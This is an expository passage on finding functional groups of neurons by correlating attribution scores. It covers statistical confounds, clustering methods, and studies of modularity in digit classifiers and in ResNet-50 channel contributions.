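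Unlike Pearson correlation, which finds neurons that push hard on the same inputs, this cosine similarity finds neurons that push towards the same answers. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit for "Austin" on one prompt and 3 on another, while a second neuron adds 3 and then 1, and neither affects any other logit. Their cosine similarity is 1 on both prompts because they always support the same word, but their scores have a correlation of −1 across the two prompts.

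*Less is More* (2024) describes a score matrix much like S, with one row per image of a single class and one column for each of the 300 most relevant neurons. It mentions that this matrix could be clustered, but its own method compares maps of where in each image a neuron matters.

Correlating activations is more established. *Functional Network* (2022) computes Pearson correlations between the activations of all hidden neurons and uses their absolute values as the strength of "functional connectivity", a term from brain imaging. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) use the Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, because they do not expect linear relationships. They average each image filter's activations over all positions and keep only correlations above 0.3.

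Horta and colleagues also include the output neurons, so their table relates hidden neurons to classes as well as to each other. They found that pairs of classes that shared many hidden neurons accounted for most of the network's mistakes. The table links hidden neurons to the output only statistically. A hidden neuron can correlate with the logit for "ship" because it responds to water, even if its outgoing weights have no effect on that logit.

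### What attribution adds

In the last hidden layer, attribution adds little when the target is a fixed logit. Neuron i's score is wᵢhᵢ, its weight times its activation, and the weight is the same on every input. Multiplying a column by a positive constant leaves its correlations unchanged, and multiplying by a negative constant reverses their signs. For neurons with nonzero weights, therefore,

correlation of scores = ± correlation of activations

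with a plus sign if the two weights have the same sign and a minus sign if they don't. A researcher who takes absolute values would get exactly the same matrix from scores as from activations. The signs alone can still be useful, since they distinguish neurons that fire together and support the answer from neurons that fire together and oppose each other.

The two matrices can differ by more than signs if the target changes from input to input, as it did for the two neurons that respond to snow. This can happen even if neither neuron lowers a logit. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both have activations of 1, 0, 1 and 0 on four pictures. The first two pictures belong to class 1 and the others to class 2. A has a weight of 2 to the class 1 logit only, and B has a weight of 2 to the class 2 logit only. The target is the logit of the correct class.

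| Picture | Correct class | Activation of A and of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations have a correlation of 1. Each column of scores has a mean of 0.5, and the products of the two columns' deviations add up to −1. The squared deviations of each column add up to 3, so the scores have a correlation of −1/3. The correlation is negative because A and B never support the correct answer on the same picture.

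The matrices can also differ when the slope varies. In earlier layers, a neuron's effect on a logit depends on which later neurons are active, so the same activation can affect the logit for one picture but not for another. Gradient-based scores then contain information about the rest of the network that activations lack.

Some of that variation is unwanted, though, because direct logit attribution in a transformer divides every score by the scale s of the residual stream, which differs between prompts. If two neurons have constant activations that would give scores of 6 and 4 before the division, their scores are 3 and 2 when s is 2, and 1.5 and 1 when s is 4. The scores have a correlation of 1 across these prompts even though neither neuron's activation changes. Multiplying each score by s removes this effect, as does using one average value of s for all prompts.

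Using slopes without activations would ignore whether the neurons activate on the data. One of Lange and colleagues' downstream measures multiplies two neurons' slopes for each output and adds up the products. In the last hidden layer of a classifier, the slopes of the logits are fixed weights, so this similarity would be the same for any set of pictures, including pictures that never activate either neuron.

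### Why use the training data

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on the training set, so that set is the natural place to look for any neurons that learned to work together. In image classification, training sets also have labels, which a researcher needs if the target is the correct class's logit. They also tend to be large, which reduces the random error in the correlations. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so the random error of a correlation near zero is about 0.004 on the training set and 0.01 on the test set.

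*Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) computes its correlations over the training set, although from activations. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) instead sets aside part of the data before training and computes correlations only on that part, to study how the network processes inputs it hasn't seen. Horta and colleagues also used test images. Researchers who study a released language model often have to use other data because they don't have its training text.

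The main argument against using training data is that the network may have memorised some of it. Suppose the scores of two neurons are independent on 9,990 pictures, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On ten other pictures, which have wrong labels that the network has memorised, both neurons score 30. These ten pictures, 0.1% of the data, raise the correlation from 0 to about 0.47. The correlation is real in the sense that both neurons help the network reproduce the ten wrong labels, but it doesn't reflect how the network handles ordinary pictures and would disappear on new ones. A Spearman correlation would be close to zero, because ranks limit how much a few extreme scores can contribute.

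Duplicates in the training text also distort the correlations. A web page that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times in every correlation, so any neurons that help the model reproduce it look like a strong group.

Even without duplicates, common inputs dominate. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) reports neurons that score highly on queries from unrelated fields, and traces some of them to option letters such as "A" and "B" or to words such as "and" and "the". The paper gives a neuron less weight the more queries it scores highly on. With 1,000 queries, a neuron that scores highly on 9 gets a weight of log(1000/10), about 4.6, and one that scores highly on 999 gets a weight of zero. This helps when ranking neurons for one query, but it would do nothing in a Pearson matrix, because Pearson correlation ignores the scale of each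 column. The researcher has to reweight the inputs instead, for example by giving every class or every next word the same total weight.

Work on biological neurons shows how much the mix of inputs can matter. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, simulated a neuron that responds only to combinations of its inputs, then fitted a model in which each input has a separate effect. With independent inputs, this model is useless by construction. When the inputs were binary and had a correlation of 0.9, it captured about 84% of the information that any model could recover, even though the neuron's response rule was the same. Safaai and Sabatini recommend changing the weights of the input states while keeping the neuron's response fixed, to check whether the conclusion still holds. The same test takes little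 computation for a correlation matrix because it reuses the scores.

A reasonable compromise is to build the matrix on training data and recompute it on held-out data of the same kind. If a block of high correlations appears in both matrices, memorised examples can't explain it. Shilov and colleagues go further and test their groups by ablation on ten million prompts that they did not use for discovery.

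### When the class explains the correlation

Two neurons can correlate merely because both contribute to the same class, like the earlier pair that respond to the bar and the stroke of a 7. Suppose such a pair has these scores on eight pictures, with the logit for 7 as the target throughout:

| | Four pictures of sevens | Four other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Neuron B | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

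The correlation over all eight pictures is 0.67. Among the sevens it is exactly 0, because knowing that A scored 3 doesn't help predict B's score.

The covariance splits neatly into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within classes + covariance of the class means

In the example, the total covariance is 1 and the average covariance within classes is 0. Both neurons have a mean score of 2 on sevens and 0 on the other pictures, and the covariance of these means is 1. The whole correlation therefore comes from the difference between sevens and the other pictures.

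One remedy is to compute a separate matrix for each class, or to subtract each neuron's class mean from its scores before correlating them. Another is the partial correlation, which measures the relation that remains after accounting for a third variable c:

(r_AB − r_Ac × r_Bc) / √((1 − r_Ac²)(1 − r_Bc²))

Here c is 1 for sevens and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has a correlation of about 0.82 with c, and the product of these two correlations is 0.67, so the numerator is zero. c could also be a measured property such as pen stroke thickness, which might raise many neurons' scores at once. But researchers can only correct for causes they have thought of and measured.

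*NeuCEPT* (2022) also notes that the neurons that contribute most to a class on average often respond similarly to almost all of its pictures, so they reveal little about how the network treats those pictures differently. In the image classifier Inception-v3, it identifies one neuron for goldfish and another for bees that are not among the most active for their class. Each divides its class into two visibly different sets of pictures. A within-class matrix would be more likely to reveal such neurons because their scores vary within the class.

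But subtracting the class means can also remove the evidence that two neurons share a function, so low within-class correlation does not prove that they do separate things. For example, if two neurons both recognise sevens, and each scores 2 on every seven and 0 on everything else, the subtraction leaves every score at 0, with no variation to correlate.

A method that looks for groups of neurons should not use the partial correlation of two neurons given all the others in the layer. Partial correlation is meant to leave only direct relations, but it tends to hide large groups. Suppose every pair in a group of ten neurons has a correlation of 0.9. Given the other eight, each pair has a partial correlation of only about 0.11, because those eight already account for almost everything the two have in common.

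### Negative correlations from a fixed total

Researchers sometimes divide each neuron's score by the total for that input, so that confident and uncertain predictions count equally. This forces some correlations to be negative. If n neurons are statistically interchangeable, each with variance σ² and with the same correlation ρ between any two, the variance of their total is

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

A constant total has zero variance, so ρ must be −1/(n − 1). For 64 neurons this is about −0.016, which is negligible. But if three neurons contribute nearly all of the total, their correlations average about −0.5.

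Division by the total can also create positive correlations. Suppose three neurons score 1, 2 and 2 on one picture and 16, 2 and 2 on the next. Their shares are 20%, 40% and 40% on the first and 80%, 10% and 10% on the second. The last two neurons' scores haven't changed, but their shares have a correlation of 1 with each other and −1 with the first neuron's share.

The same effect can occur without deliberate normalisation, because complete scores add up to the target's change from baseline. A well-trained network gives the correct answer a probability close to 1 on nearly every training picture, so if that probability is the target, the total is almost constant. Logits vary more between pictures, which is another reason to prefer them as targets.

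### Chance and how to rule it out

With 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 pairs, so some will correlate by chance. If the scores are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of each correlation over 10,000 inputs is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. About 1,350 pairs (0.27%) will then lie more than three standard errors from zero. Raising the limit to five standard errors leaves 0.3 pairs on average. These chance correlations, at 0.03 to 0.05, would fall well below the threshold of 0.3 that Horta and colleagues used. With only 100 inputs, three standard errors would be 0.3, so some chance correlations would reach that threshold.

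The standard error formula underestimates how often rarely active neurons have large correlations by chance. Suppose each of the 1,000 neurons scores 1 on ten of the 10,000 inputs, chosen at random, and 0 on the rest. Two neurons then have about a 1% chance of both being active on at least one input. A single shared input gives a correlation of about 0.1, or ten standard errors. About 5,000 pairs would reach that level by chance.

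A better baseline comes from shuffling each column of S at random, independently of the other columns, and recomputing the correlations. Each neuron keeps the same scores, including any rare extreme ones, but loses its relation to the other neurons. After many repetitions, the largest correlations from each shuffled matrix show how large a correlation can arise by chance alone.

This baseline is easy to beat, because neurons in the same layer share their inputs and are almost never independent. Shuffling scores only among pictures of the same class is a harder test. In the example with sevens, this shuffle keeps every neuron's class means, so the shuffled correlations would still average 0.67 and the original value would not stand out. For text, researchers should keep nearby tokens together when they shuffle, for instance by moving whole documents, because ten thousand tokens from a hundred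 documents carry much less independent information than ten thousand separate prompts.

A split-half check tests the groups as well as the individual correlations. The researcher divides the inputs at random, finds groups in one half, and sorts the matrix from the other half in the same order. If the groups are due to chance, the bright blocks disappear. But class differences and a fixed total affect both halves equally, so groups they produce will pass the check. Duplicates can also land in both halves. Splitting by source is a stricter test, for example by checking groups found in web pages on encyclopedia articles.

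### Reading groups from the matrix

Before clustering, a researcher must decide how to handle negative correlations. NeuroX uses absolute values by default because neurons with opposite activations may represent the same knowledge. This makes sense for activations, since one neuron may be active exactly when another is off, and later layers can get the same information from either. With attribution scores, however, a strong negative correlation usually means that one neuron supports the answer most on the inputs where the other supports it least or opposes it. Grouping them makes the group's total effect harder to interpret, because their effects may cancel out.

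The ADAG pipeline sets negative similarities to zero for this reason. Arora and colleagues tested it on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and counted pairs of neurons in the same group whose effects on the logits were all opposed. With 64 groups, their method produced almost none, while a standard clustering algorithm applied directly to the scores produced 10.3%. The groups were not sharply separated, though. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where a score near 1 means neurons are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, and a score near 0 means they lie on the border.

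Hierarchical clustering, the simplest way to form groups, starts with every neuron alone and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. NeuroX defines the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|, takes the average distance between the members of two groups, and stops merging at a distance of 0.5. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.75, B and C have a correlation of 0.6, and A and C have a correlation of 0. The distances are 0.25, 0.4 and 1, so A and B merge first. C's average distance to the pair is then (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, which is above 0.5, so C stays out. If the rule used only the closest member of each group, the distance would be 0.4 and C would join, even though it has no correlation with A. That rule can produce long chains in which the neurons at the two ends are unrelated.

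Community detection treats the matrix as a graph, with neurons as points and correlations as the strengths of the links between them. The algorithm searches for sets of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. A common standard for what counts as strong is the modularity score, which uses the chance model mentioned earlier for Lange and colleagues' groups. Shilov and colleagues run the Leiden algorithm on their table of co-occurrence z-scores. The ADAG pipeline uses spectral clustering, which places similar neurons near each other in a space with few dimensions and then divides them into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups in ADAG, so if they choose 64, the algorithm returns 64 groups whether or not the network contains 64 functions.

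Most of these methods put each neuron in only one group. *Neuronal graphs* (2020), a guide to graph methods for recordings of living neurons, notes that overlapping communities suit circuits in which a neuron contributes to several pathways. The same is probably true of artificial networks. A neuron that helps recognise both sevens and ones would have moderate correlations with two groups, but a strict division would assign it to only one. Sparse dictionaries, such as the one Melander and colleagues use, let a neuron belong to several patterns.

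No method that starts from pairs can find every kind of group. Suppose A and B are independent and each score 0 or 1 with equal probability, and C scores 1 exactly when one of them does but not both. Any two of the three have a correlation of zero, even though any two together determine the third. Total correlation detects this dependence. It is the sum of the scores' individual uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty, which here is 3 bits minus 2 bits, or 1 bit. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) applies the idea to activations in digit networks, searching for related hidden neurons within clusters of similar inputs. It includes the logits in the search, so the results also indicate which classes each group of neurons is related to.

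## Two tests on small classifiers

Lu and Ester found groups in a score matrix without comparing neurons in pairs. Lange and colleagues compared neurons in pairs using eight measures of similarity and checked whether the measures led to the same groups.

### Grouping neurons and inputs together

Lu and Ester hypothesise that trained networks, like brains, have separate modules for separate tasks. In their hypothetical example, 20 of the 100 neurons in a hidden layer specialise in predicting one class and another 20 in predicting a second. To look for such modules, they score every neuron in one hidden layer of a trained network on each of a set of inputs, using guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or conductance. They then apply biclustering to the resulting score matrix.

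Ordinary clustering sorts either the rows or the columns of a table, while biclustering selects some of both. A bicluster is a set of neurons together with a set of inputs on which those neurons' scores follow a common pattern, such as all being high. In a made-up example, two neurons have these scores on eight pictures:

| Pictures | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 0 |
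| 5 and 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over all eight pictures is exactly 0, so a correlation matrix gives no reason to group A and B. A biclustering algorithm could group them on pictures 1 and 2. If both pictures show a seven with a crossbar, A and B may work together on that kind of seven and separately on everything else. The algorithm also lists the pictures in the group, whereas a researcher with a correlation matrix has to go back to the scores to find them.

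However, two unrelated neurons would produce the same table if each scored 3 on a random half of the pictures. Any two neurons that are often active will share some inputs, so a small block is weak evidence that they are related. Suppose each of 64 neurons scores highly on a random 10% of 10,000 pictures. Any two would share about 100 pictures, any three about 10 and any four about one. Chance would therefore produce a block of two neurons and 100 pictures, but almost never one of five neurons and 50 pictures. Shuffling the scores, as for correlations, would show how large a block can arise by chance.

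Lu and Ester divide the layer into disjoint groups of neurons, which loses some of the method's flexibility. If neuron A also formed a block with a third neuron on pictures 3 and 4, A could still belong to only one of the two groups.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues also sort neurons and inputs at the same time, but they use a language model's activations instead of attribution scores.

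### What Lu and Ester found

The groups were very sparse, with only a few neurons mattering for predicting any small set of similar inputs. Lu and Ester call this unsurprising. In a ReLU network, the sparsity may partly result from the scoring rule, because any rule that multiplies a neuron's activation by a slope gives a score of zero to a neuron that is off.

They were more surprised that the inputs in each group shared clear visual patterns, even though the algorithm had no labels. But the scores come from the network's output, where a trained classifier has already sorted the inputs into classes. If the target is each picture's top logit, pictures of the same class will tend to have similar scores, so a clustering algorithm can recover the classes without labels. A block that splits a class, for example by separating sevens with a crossbar from sevens without, would be better evidence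 of a module, because class membership alone could not produce that split.

Lu and Ester also ablated the groups and concluded that the groups play a critical role in telling inputs apart. Ablation should do some damage anyway, because the method selects neurons with high scores. A more informative test would compare removing one group with removing the same number of equally high-scoring neurons drawn from several groups. For example, removing one group might cut accuracy from 95% to 40% on the pictures associated with it and to 93% on the rest, while removing the mixed set cuts accuracy to 70% on both. This would show that the group's neurons matter for the same inputs, although each neuron might still contribute independently.

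*Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021) assesses a division of neurons by the importance of each set, meaning how much the network's performance depends on it, and by its coherence, meaning whether its neurons share a function. These properties need separate tests because ablating a random set that happens to include a few vital neurons could damage performance even if the neurons share no function.

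### Four ways to compare two neurons

Lange and colleagues define a module as a cluster of neurons with similar functions, which leaves open what makes two functions similar. They measure similarity in four ways, each of which gives one number for every pair of neurons in a layer.

| Measure | Family | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | How the two activations vary across pictures |
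| Input sensitivity | Upstream | How the two activations would respond to small changes in each pixel |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | How small changes in the two neurons would affect each logit |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | How much one neuron's effect on the error depends on the other's activation |

Input sensitivity compares neurons' slopes instead of the activations that covariance uses. For each picture, a neuron has 784 slopes, one per pixel, which measure how much its activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The measure multiplies two neurons' slopes pixel by pixel, adds up the products and averages the sums over all pictures. In the first hidden layer of a ReLU network, a neuron's slopes are its incoming weights when it is active and zero when it isn't. The similarity of two neurons in that layer is therefore the dot product of their incoming weights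 multiplied by the share of pictures on which both are active.

Output sensitivity does the same for the two neurons' effects on the ten logits, so it includes any effect they have on all logits equally.

The loss Hessian removes that shared part. The loss is the error that training reduces, and the Hessian is the table of its second derivatives, here with respect to pairs of activations:

∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ

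If the loss L is minus the log-probability of the correct digit, as is usual for classifiers, the second derivative in the last hidden layer equals the covariance of the two neurons' outgoing weights across the digits, with each digit weighted by the probability the network gives it. Suppose two digits have a probability of 50% each, and both neurons have a weight of 1 to the first digit's logit and −1 to the second's. The second derivative is then 1. If the first digit's probability rises to 99%, the second derivative falls to about 0.04. Pictures on which the network is uncertain therefore count far more in this measure than in output sensitivity.

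All four measures take the absolute value after averaging over the pictures. For instance, if two neurons affect the logits in the same way on half of the pictures and in exactly opposite ways on the other half, their output sensitivity is zero.

Lange and colleagues also compute a normalised version of each measure, dividing a pair's similarity by the geometric mean of the two neurons' similarities to themselves. This makes eight measures in total. The normalised covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between activations.

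### The modularity score

For each of the eight measures, Lange and colleagues search for the division of the layer with the highest modularity score, Q. The calculation leaves out each neuron's similarity to itself. For every group, it takes the share of all remaining similarity that lies between the group's own members and subtracts the share expected by chance:

Q = sum over groups of (share inside the group − (share attached to the group)²)

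The share attached to a group includes its members' similarities to all other neurons, inside and outside the group. Suppose a layer has four neurons. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, as do C and D, and the other four pairs have a similarity of 0.1. The six pairs total 2.2, and 1.8 of that, or 82%, lies inside the groups {A, B} and {C, D}. Half of the similarity is attached to each group, so the share expected by chance inside each is 0.5² = 0.25, and Q is 0.82 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.32. Putting all four neurons in one group gives a Q of 1 − 1 = 0.

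The highest possible Q depends on the number of groups. With *g* groups of equal size and no similarity between them, Q is 1 − 1/*g*, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.83 for six. A network with two perfectly separate modules can therefore score lower than one with six modules that are not quite separate.

Finding the best division exactly is infeasible for large layers, so Lange and colleagues use an approximation. The algorithm first splits the layer in two repeatedly, keeping each split that raises Q. It then picks neurons at random and tries moving each one to another group, occasionally accepting a slightly lower Q to avoid getting stuck. They found that both stages improved the result.

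The algorithm also determines the number of groups. For layers of 64 neurons it rarely found more than six, counting small groups as less than a full group. Untrained networks with random weights produced similar numbers of groups. Lange and colleagues suggest that the number depends more on the digit pictures than on anything the network learned.

They also warn that a high Q does not necessarily mean a network has a modular design. The chance model comes from the study of graphs in which links form at random, and it isn't clear that it gives the right expectation for similarities between neurons. The search for the best division also tends to find some positive Q even in random data. They therefore computed Q for 100 untrained networks of each architecture as a comparison.

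### Dropout produced copies

The main experiment used digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Lange and colleagues trained 270 of them, nine for each of 30 training settings, and discarded 21 with less than 80% accuracy on test pictures. They computed all similarities on test pictures, so memorised training examples could not have produced the groups.

The settings varied three kinds of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, here between 5% and 70% of them. An L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights to the loss, and an L1 penalty adds their absolute values, which pushes many weights towards zero.

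Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower the modularity score by spreading each function over many neurons. They expected the L2 penalty to make little difference and the L1 penalty to raise the score by cutting connections between groups. Instead, dropout raised the score more than either penalty, particularly for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. L2 also raised it, while L1 had a surprisingly weak effect. The two penalties left similar proportions of the weights close to zero, which may be why their results were alike.

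The number of groups barely changed as dropout increased, so the higher scores cannot be due to more groups. Instead, the neurons within each group became more similar. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout turned neurons into near-copies of each other, perhaps so that the next layer would still get the same information if one of them were switched off.

Copies of a neuron would form equally bright blocks in a matrix of attribution scores. Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights have the same score on every picture, so their correlation is 1. Five copies of a detector for the top bar of a 7 act like one strong detector, whereas a functional unit might consist of five neurons that detect different parts of the digit. Removing neurons one at a time would help to distinguish these cases. Removing one copy should do little damage to the network's performance, while removing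 the only neuron that detects a particular part should do more.

Lange and colleagues repeated the experiment with wider networks (two hidden layers of 256 neurons) and deeper ones (five layers of 64). Dropout still raised the score in the wider networks, but its advantage over the other methods was much smaller. There was also some sign that L1 raised the downstream scores, as they had first predicted, although slightly stronger penalties damaged accuracy. In the deeper networks, dropout had an even larger effect on the upstream measures. Its effect on upstream measures was strongest in early layers, and its effect on downstream measures was strongest in later layers.

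### Upstream and downstream groups differ

The modularity score reflects how clear the groups are, but two measures can give the same score for completely different groups. Lange and colleagues therefore compared the group assignments directly, always within the same layer of the same network. They used an index that is close to 1 if knowing a neuron's group under one measure helps predict its group under the other, and small if the two groupings are unrelated.

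Measures from the same family usually agreed well, and normalising them made little difference on average. Upstream and downstream measures agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight to give broadly similar results, so this was their fourth wrong prediction. The split also appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

One possible explanation was that each similarity matrix had many good divisions and the algorithm had found different ones. To test this, they calculated Q for each measure's groups on the other measure's matrix and averaged the two results. If the groups were alternative solutions, they should score well on both matrices. This transfer test confirmed the overall pattern.

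The two downstream measures also agreed in untrained networks, so agreement within a family is weaker evidence than it may seem. The formula for the loss Hessian probably explains much of this agreement in the last hidden layer. An untrained network gives all ten digits roughly equal probabilities, so the Hessian is about one tenth of the output sensitivity, minus a correction for any effect the neurons have on all logits equally. This correction is usually small when the weights are random, so the two measures should produce similar groups whatever the network does.

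The upstream measures, by contrast, agreed with one another only after training. They agreed little in networks with weak regularisation and much more as regularisation became stronger. Training also slightly increased agreement between the upstream and downstream measures, but a large gap remained. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream groups agreed moderately with those from the unnormalised downstream measures.

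### What this means for attribution scores

None of the eight measures is a correlation of attribution scores, so the experiment does not directly show which groups a matrix of those correlations would produce. But gradient times activation multiplies an upstream quantity (the activation) by a downstream one (the gradient). If upstream and downstream measures group the neurons differently, correlations of the product can match either grouping or neither.

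In the last hidden layer, scores against a fixed logit have the same correlations as activations, apart from sign. The absolute values of these correlations are therefore exactly the normalised covariance that Lange and colleagues used as one of their upstream measures. Groups built from these scores would differ from the downstream groups just as much as the upstream groups did, even though the scores measure effects on a logit.

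A target that changes between pictures can reverse this. Suppose the last hidden layer has four neurons and the network distinguishes two classes. A and B always have the same activation, as do C and D. A and C have a weight of 10 to the class 1 logit and 1 to the class 2 logit, while B and D have these weights swapped. Upstream measures would group A with B, and downstream measures would group A with C.

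There are eight pictures, four from each class. Within each class, the pictures cover every combination of the two pairs being on (an activation of 1) or off (an activation of 0). The scores then have these correlations:

| Pair | What the neurons share | Target: class 1 logit | Target: correct class's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Activations | 1 | −0.14 |
| A and C | Outgoing weights | 0 | 0.29 |
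| A and D | Neither | 0 | −0.29 |

The matrix reproduces the upstream groups when the target is fixed. When the target is the correct class's logit, the matrix groups A with C, as in the downstream groups. The network, pictures and scoring rule are the same in both columns, so calling either set of groups the network's modules requires further argument. The second set is also less distinct, because A and C share only their outgoing weights and are often active on different pictures.

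In earlier layers, where slopes vary between pictures, the correlation could fall anywhere between these cases. A researcher can check this by computing an upstream and a downstream matrix for the same layer, then applying the transfer test to both of them and to the correlation matrix.

### Combining the two sides

The ADAG pipeline of Arora and colleagues instead compares the input and output sides separately, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is low if either one is low. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons that respond to the same words but support different answers would therefore get a low value, as would two that support the same answer for different reasons. This makes the groups easier to interpret, but it could also separate neurons that detect different parts of a digit and support the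 same logit, even though many people would consider them a module.

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, combined the two sides earlier and more simply. The method describes each hidden neuron by a list of correlations between its activation and each of the network's inputs and outputs. For digit pictures of 14 by 14 pixels, the list has 196 numbers for the inputs and 10 for the outputs. If one neuron's list is another's with all signs reversed, Watanabe treats the two neurons as having the same role and flips the signs of one list. Hierarchical clustering then groups neurons with similar lists, and the average list of each group describes its role.

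When the method divided the digit network into four groups, one group responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7. Its activation correlated positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7. Dividing the groups further did not always produce groups with clear roles. For one of the smaller groups, the correlation with every output was below 0.2 in magnitude.

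Watanabe also trained a network to predict the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months of data. At the coarsest level, there were three groups of neurons with similar output correlations, lowest for radish, higher for taro and highest for carrot, but the groups relied on different inputs. The first depended strongly on prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier, while the second used nearly all months about equally. Clustering by outputs alone would probably have merged these groups and hidden that only some neurons followed the seasons.

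Inputs supply 196 of the 206 numbers for each neuron in the digit classifier, so two neurons with similar inputs could be clustered together even if their output correlations differed considerably. The output correlations, like those of Horta and colleagues, do not show that a neuron affects an output. Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to determine which clustering criterion best explains a network, since interpretability has no mathematical definition.

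### From digit networks to large models

Lange and colleagues found that a trained network's neurons can form clear groups under each of two reasonable definitions of function, and that the two groupings need not match. Neurons that respond alike therefore do not always act alike. The result held across different widths, depths and kinds of regularisation, so it is unlikely to be specific to one architecture.

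These tests do not show how wide the gap is in large models. The networks were all fully connected digit classifiers with at most 256 neurons per layer. Lange and colleagues note that recognising digits may not divide into meaningful subtasks, and they think the upstream and downstream groups might match better in larger models with more structured tasks. A language model has to handle grammar, facts and arithmetic, for example, and neurons that respond to numbers may also tend to affect the logits of numbers. But a larger model may also contain more neurons that respond to the same text and support different next words.

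Repeating the comparison in a large model would be feasible. Computing output sensitivity directly takes one backward pass per logit, which means ten per picture in a digit network but more than 100,000 per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher could instead sum the logits with random plus and minus signs and compute the slope of that sum with respect to each neuron in a single backward pass. The product of two neurons' slopes equals their output sensitivity on average, so averaging this product over many prompts would give a usable estimate.

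## Image channels grouped by their contributions in ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is far larger than the digit networks. It sorts photos into 1,000 classes, and each of its 16 blocks of layers outputs between 256 and 2,048 channels. Melander and colleagues looked for groups among these channels with a method they call contribution decomposition, or CODEC. They presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

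### The contribution matrix

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. Integrated gradients with ten points scored each channel's contribution to the highest logit, and the scores were summed over positions. Each block's scores form a transposed score matrix, with one row per channel and one column per image. Scoring all 16 blocks took about 4.1 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.3 hours for a rule that uses a single gradient.

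The first finding is that contributions are sparser than activations, meaning that fewer channels account for most of the total. Melander and colleagues measure this with the Hoyer index, which for *n* channels equals

(√n − sum of absolute scores / √(sum of squared scores)) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all channels have equally large scores and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero score. It is 0.74 for four channels with scores of 6, 2, 0 and 0. Contributions had a higher index than activations in every block, and the index for contributions rose with depth. The researchers conclude that only a small share of the channels matters for each decision.

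Part of this difference is arithmetic. If four channels each have an activation of 2, the activations have an index of 0, but slopes of 3, 1, 0 and 0 turn them into the scores above, which have an index of 0.74. Assigning slopes to the channels at random would usually make the scores more uneven too, so shuffling the slopes would show how much of the sparsity is due to how the network is organised.

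In early blocks, channels with large positive contributions at some positions usually had large negative contributions at others. This relation weakened with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are similar across neighbouring positions, and that contributions of both signs help remove this redundancy, much as cells in the retina do. This makes correlations between summed scores less reliable in early blocks. For example, if a channel's positive contributions add up to 100 and its negative ones to −97, its total is 3, and a 3% increase in the positive part would double it.

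The contributions became more varied with depth. The researchers averaged each channel's scores over the images of each class and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Accounting for 95% of the variance took more directions in later blocks, and more for contributions than for activations.

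### How the modes work

To find groups, Melander and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on each block's table. It approximates the scores for an image as a sum of recurring patterns, called modes:

scores ≈ loading₁ × mode₁ + loading₂ × mode₂ + …

A mode is a list of weights, one per channel, that stays the same for all images. The loadings measure how strongly each mode is present in a particular image, and a small network computes them from that image's scores. Training adjusts the modes and this network to minimize the squared error of the approximation. The standard version has three times as many modes as channels, so a block with 2,048 channels can have up to 6,144 modes.

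Two constraints keep the modes readable. No weight can be negative, so modes can't cancel each other out. The loadings also pass through a sigmoid, which maps them to values between 0 and 1, and the autoencoder then sets every loading below 0.9 to zero. An active mode therefore has a loading between 0.9 and 1, which makes the loadings nearly binary.

The autoencoder receives only positive contributions, but the paper describes this step in two ways. A formula in its supplement sums contributions over positions and then removes negative totals, whereas the procedure it describes for transformers separates positive and negative contributions before summing. A channel that scores 4 in one corner and −4 in another would get 0 under the formula and 4 under the transformer procedure, so anyone repeating the analysis would need to check the code.

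### Overlapping and separate groups

A channel can have a large weight in several modes. In a made-up example, the first mode has weights of 2, 1 and 0 for channels A, B and C, and the second has weights of 0, 1 and 2. Four images show every combination of the two modes:

| Active modes | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
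| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and C, while A and C have a correlation of 0 with each other. The correlation matrix therefore gives some indication of the overlap, which a strict division into groups would lose.

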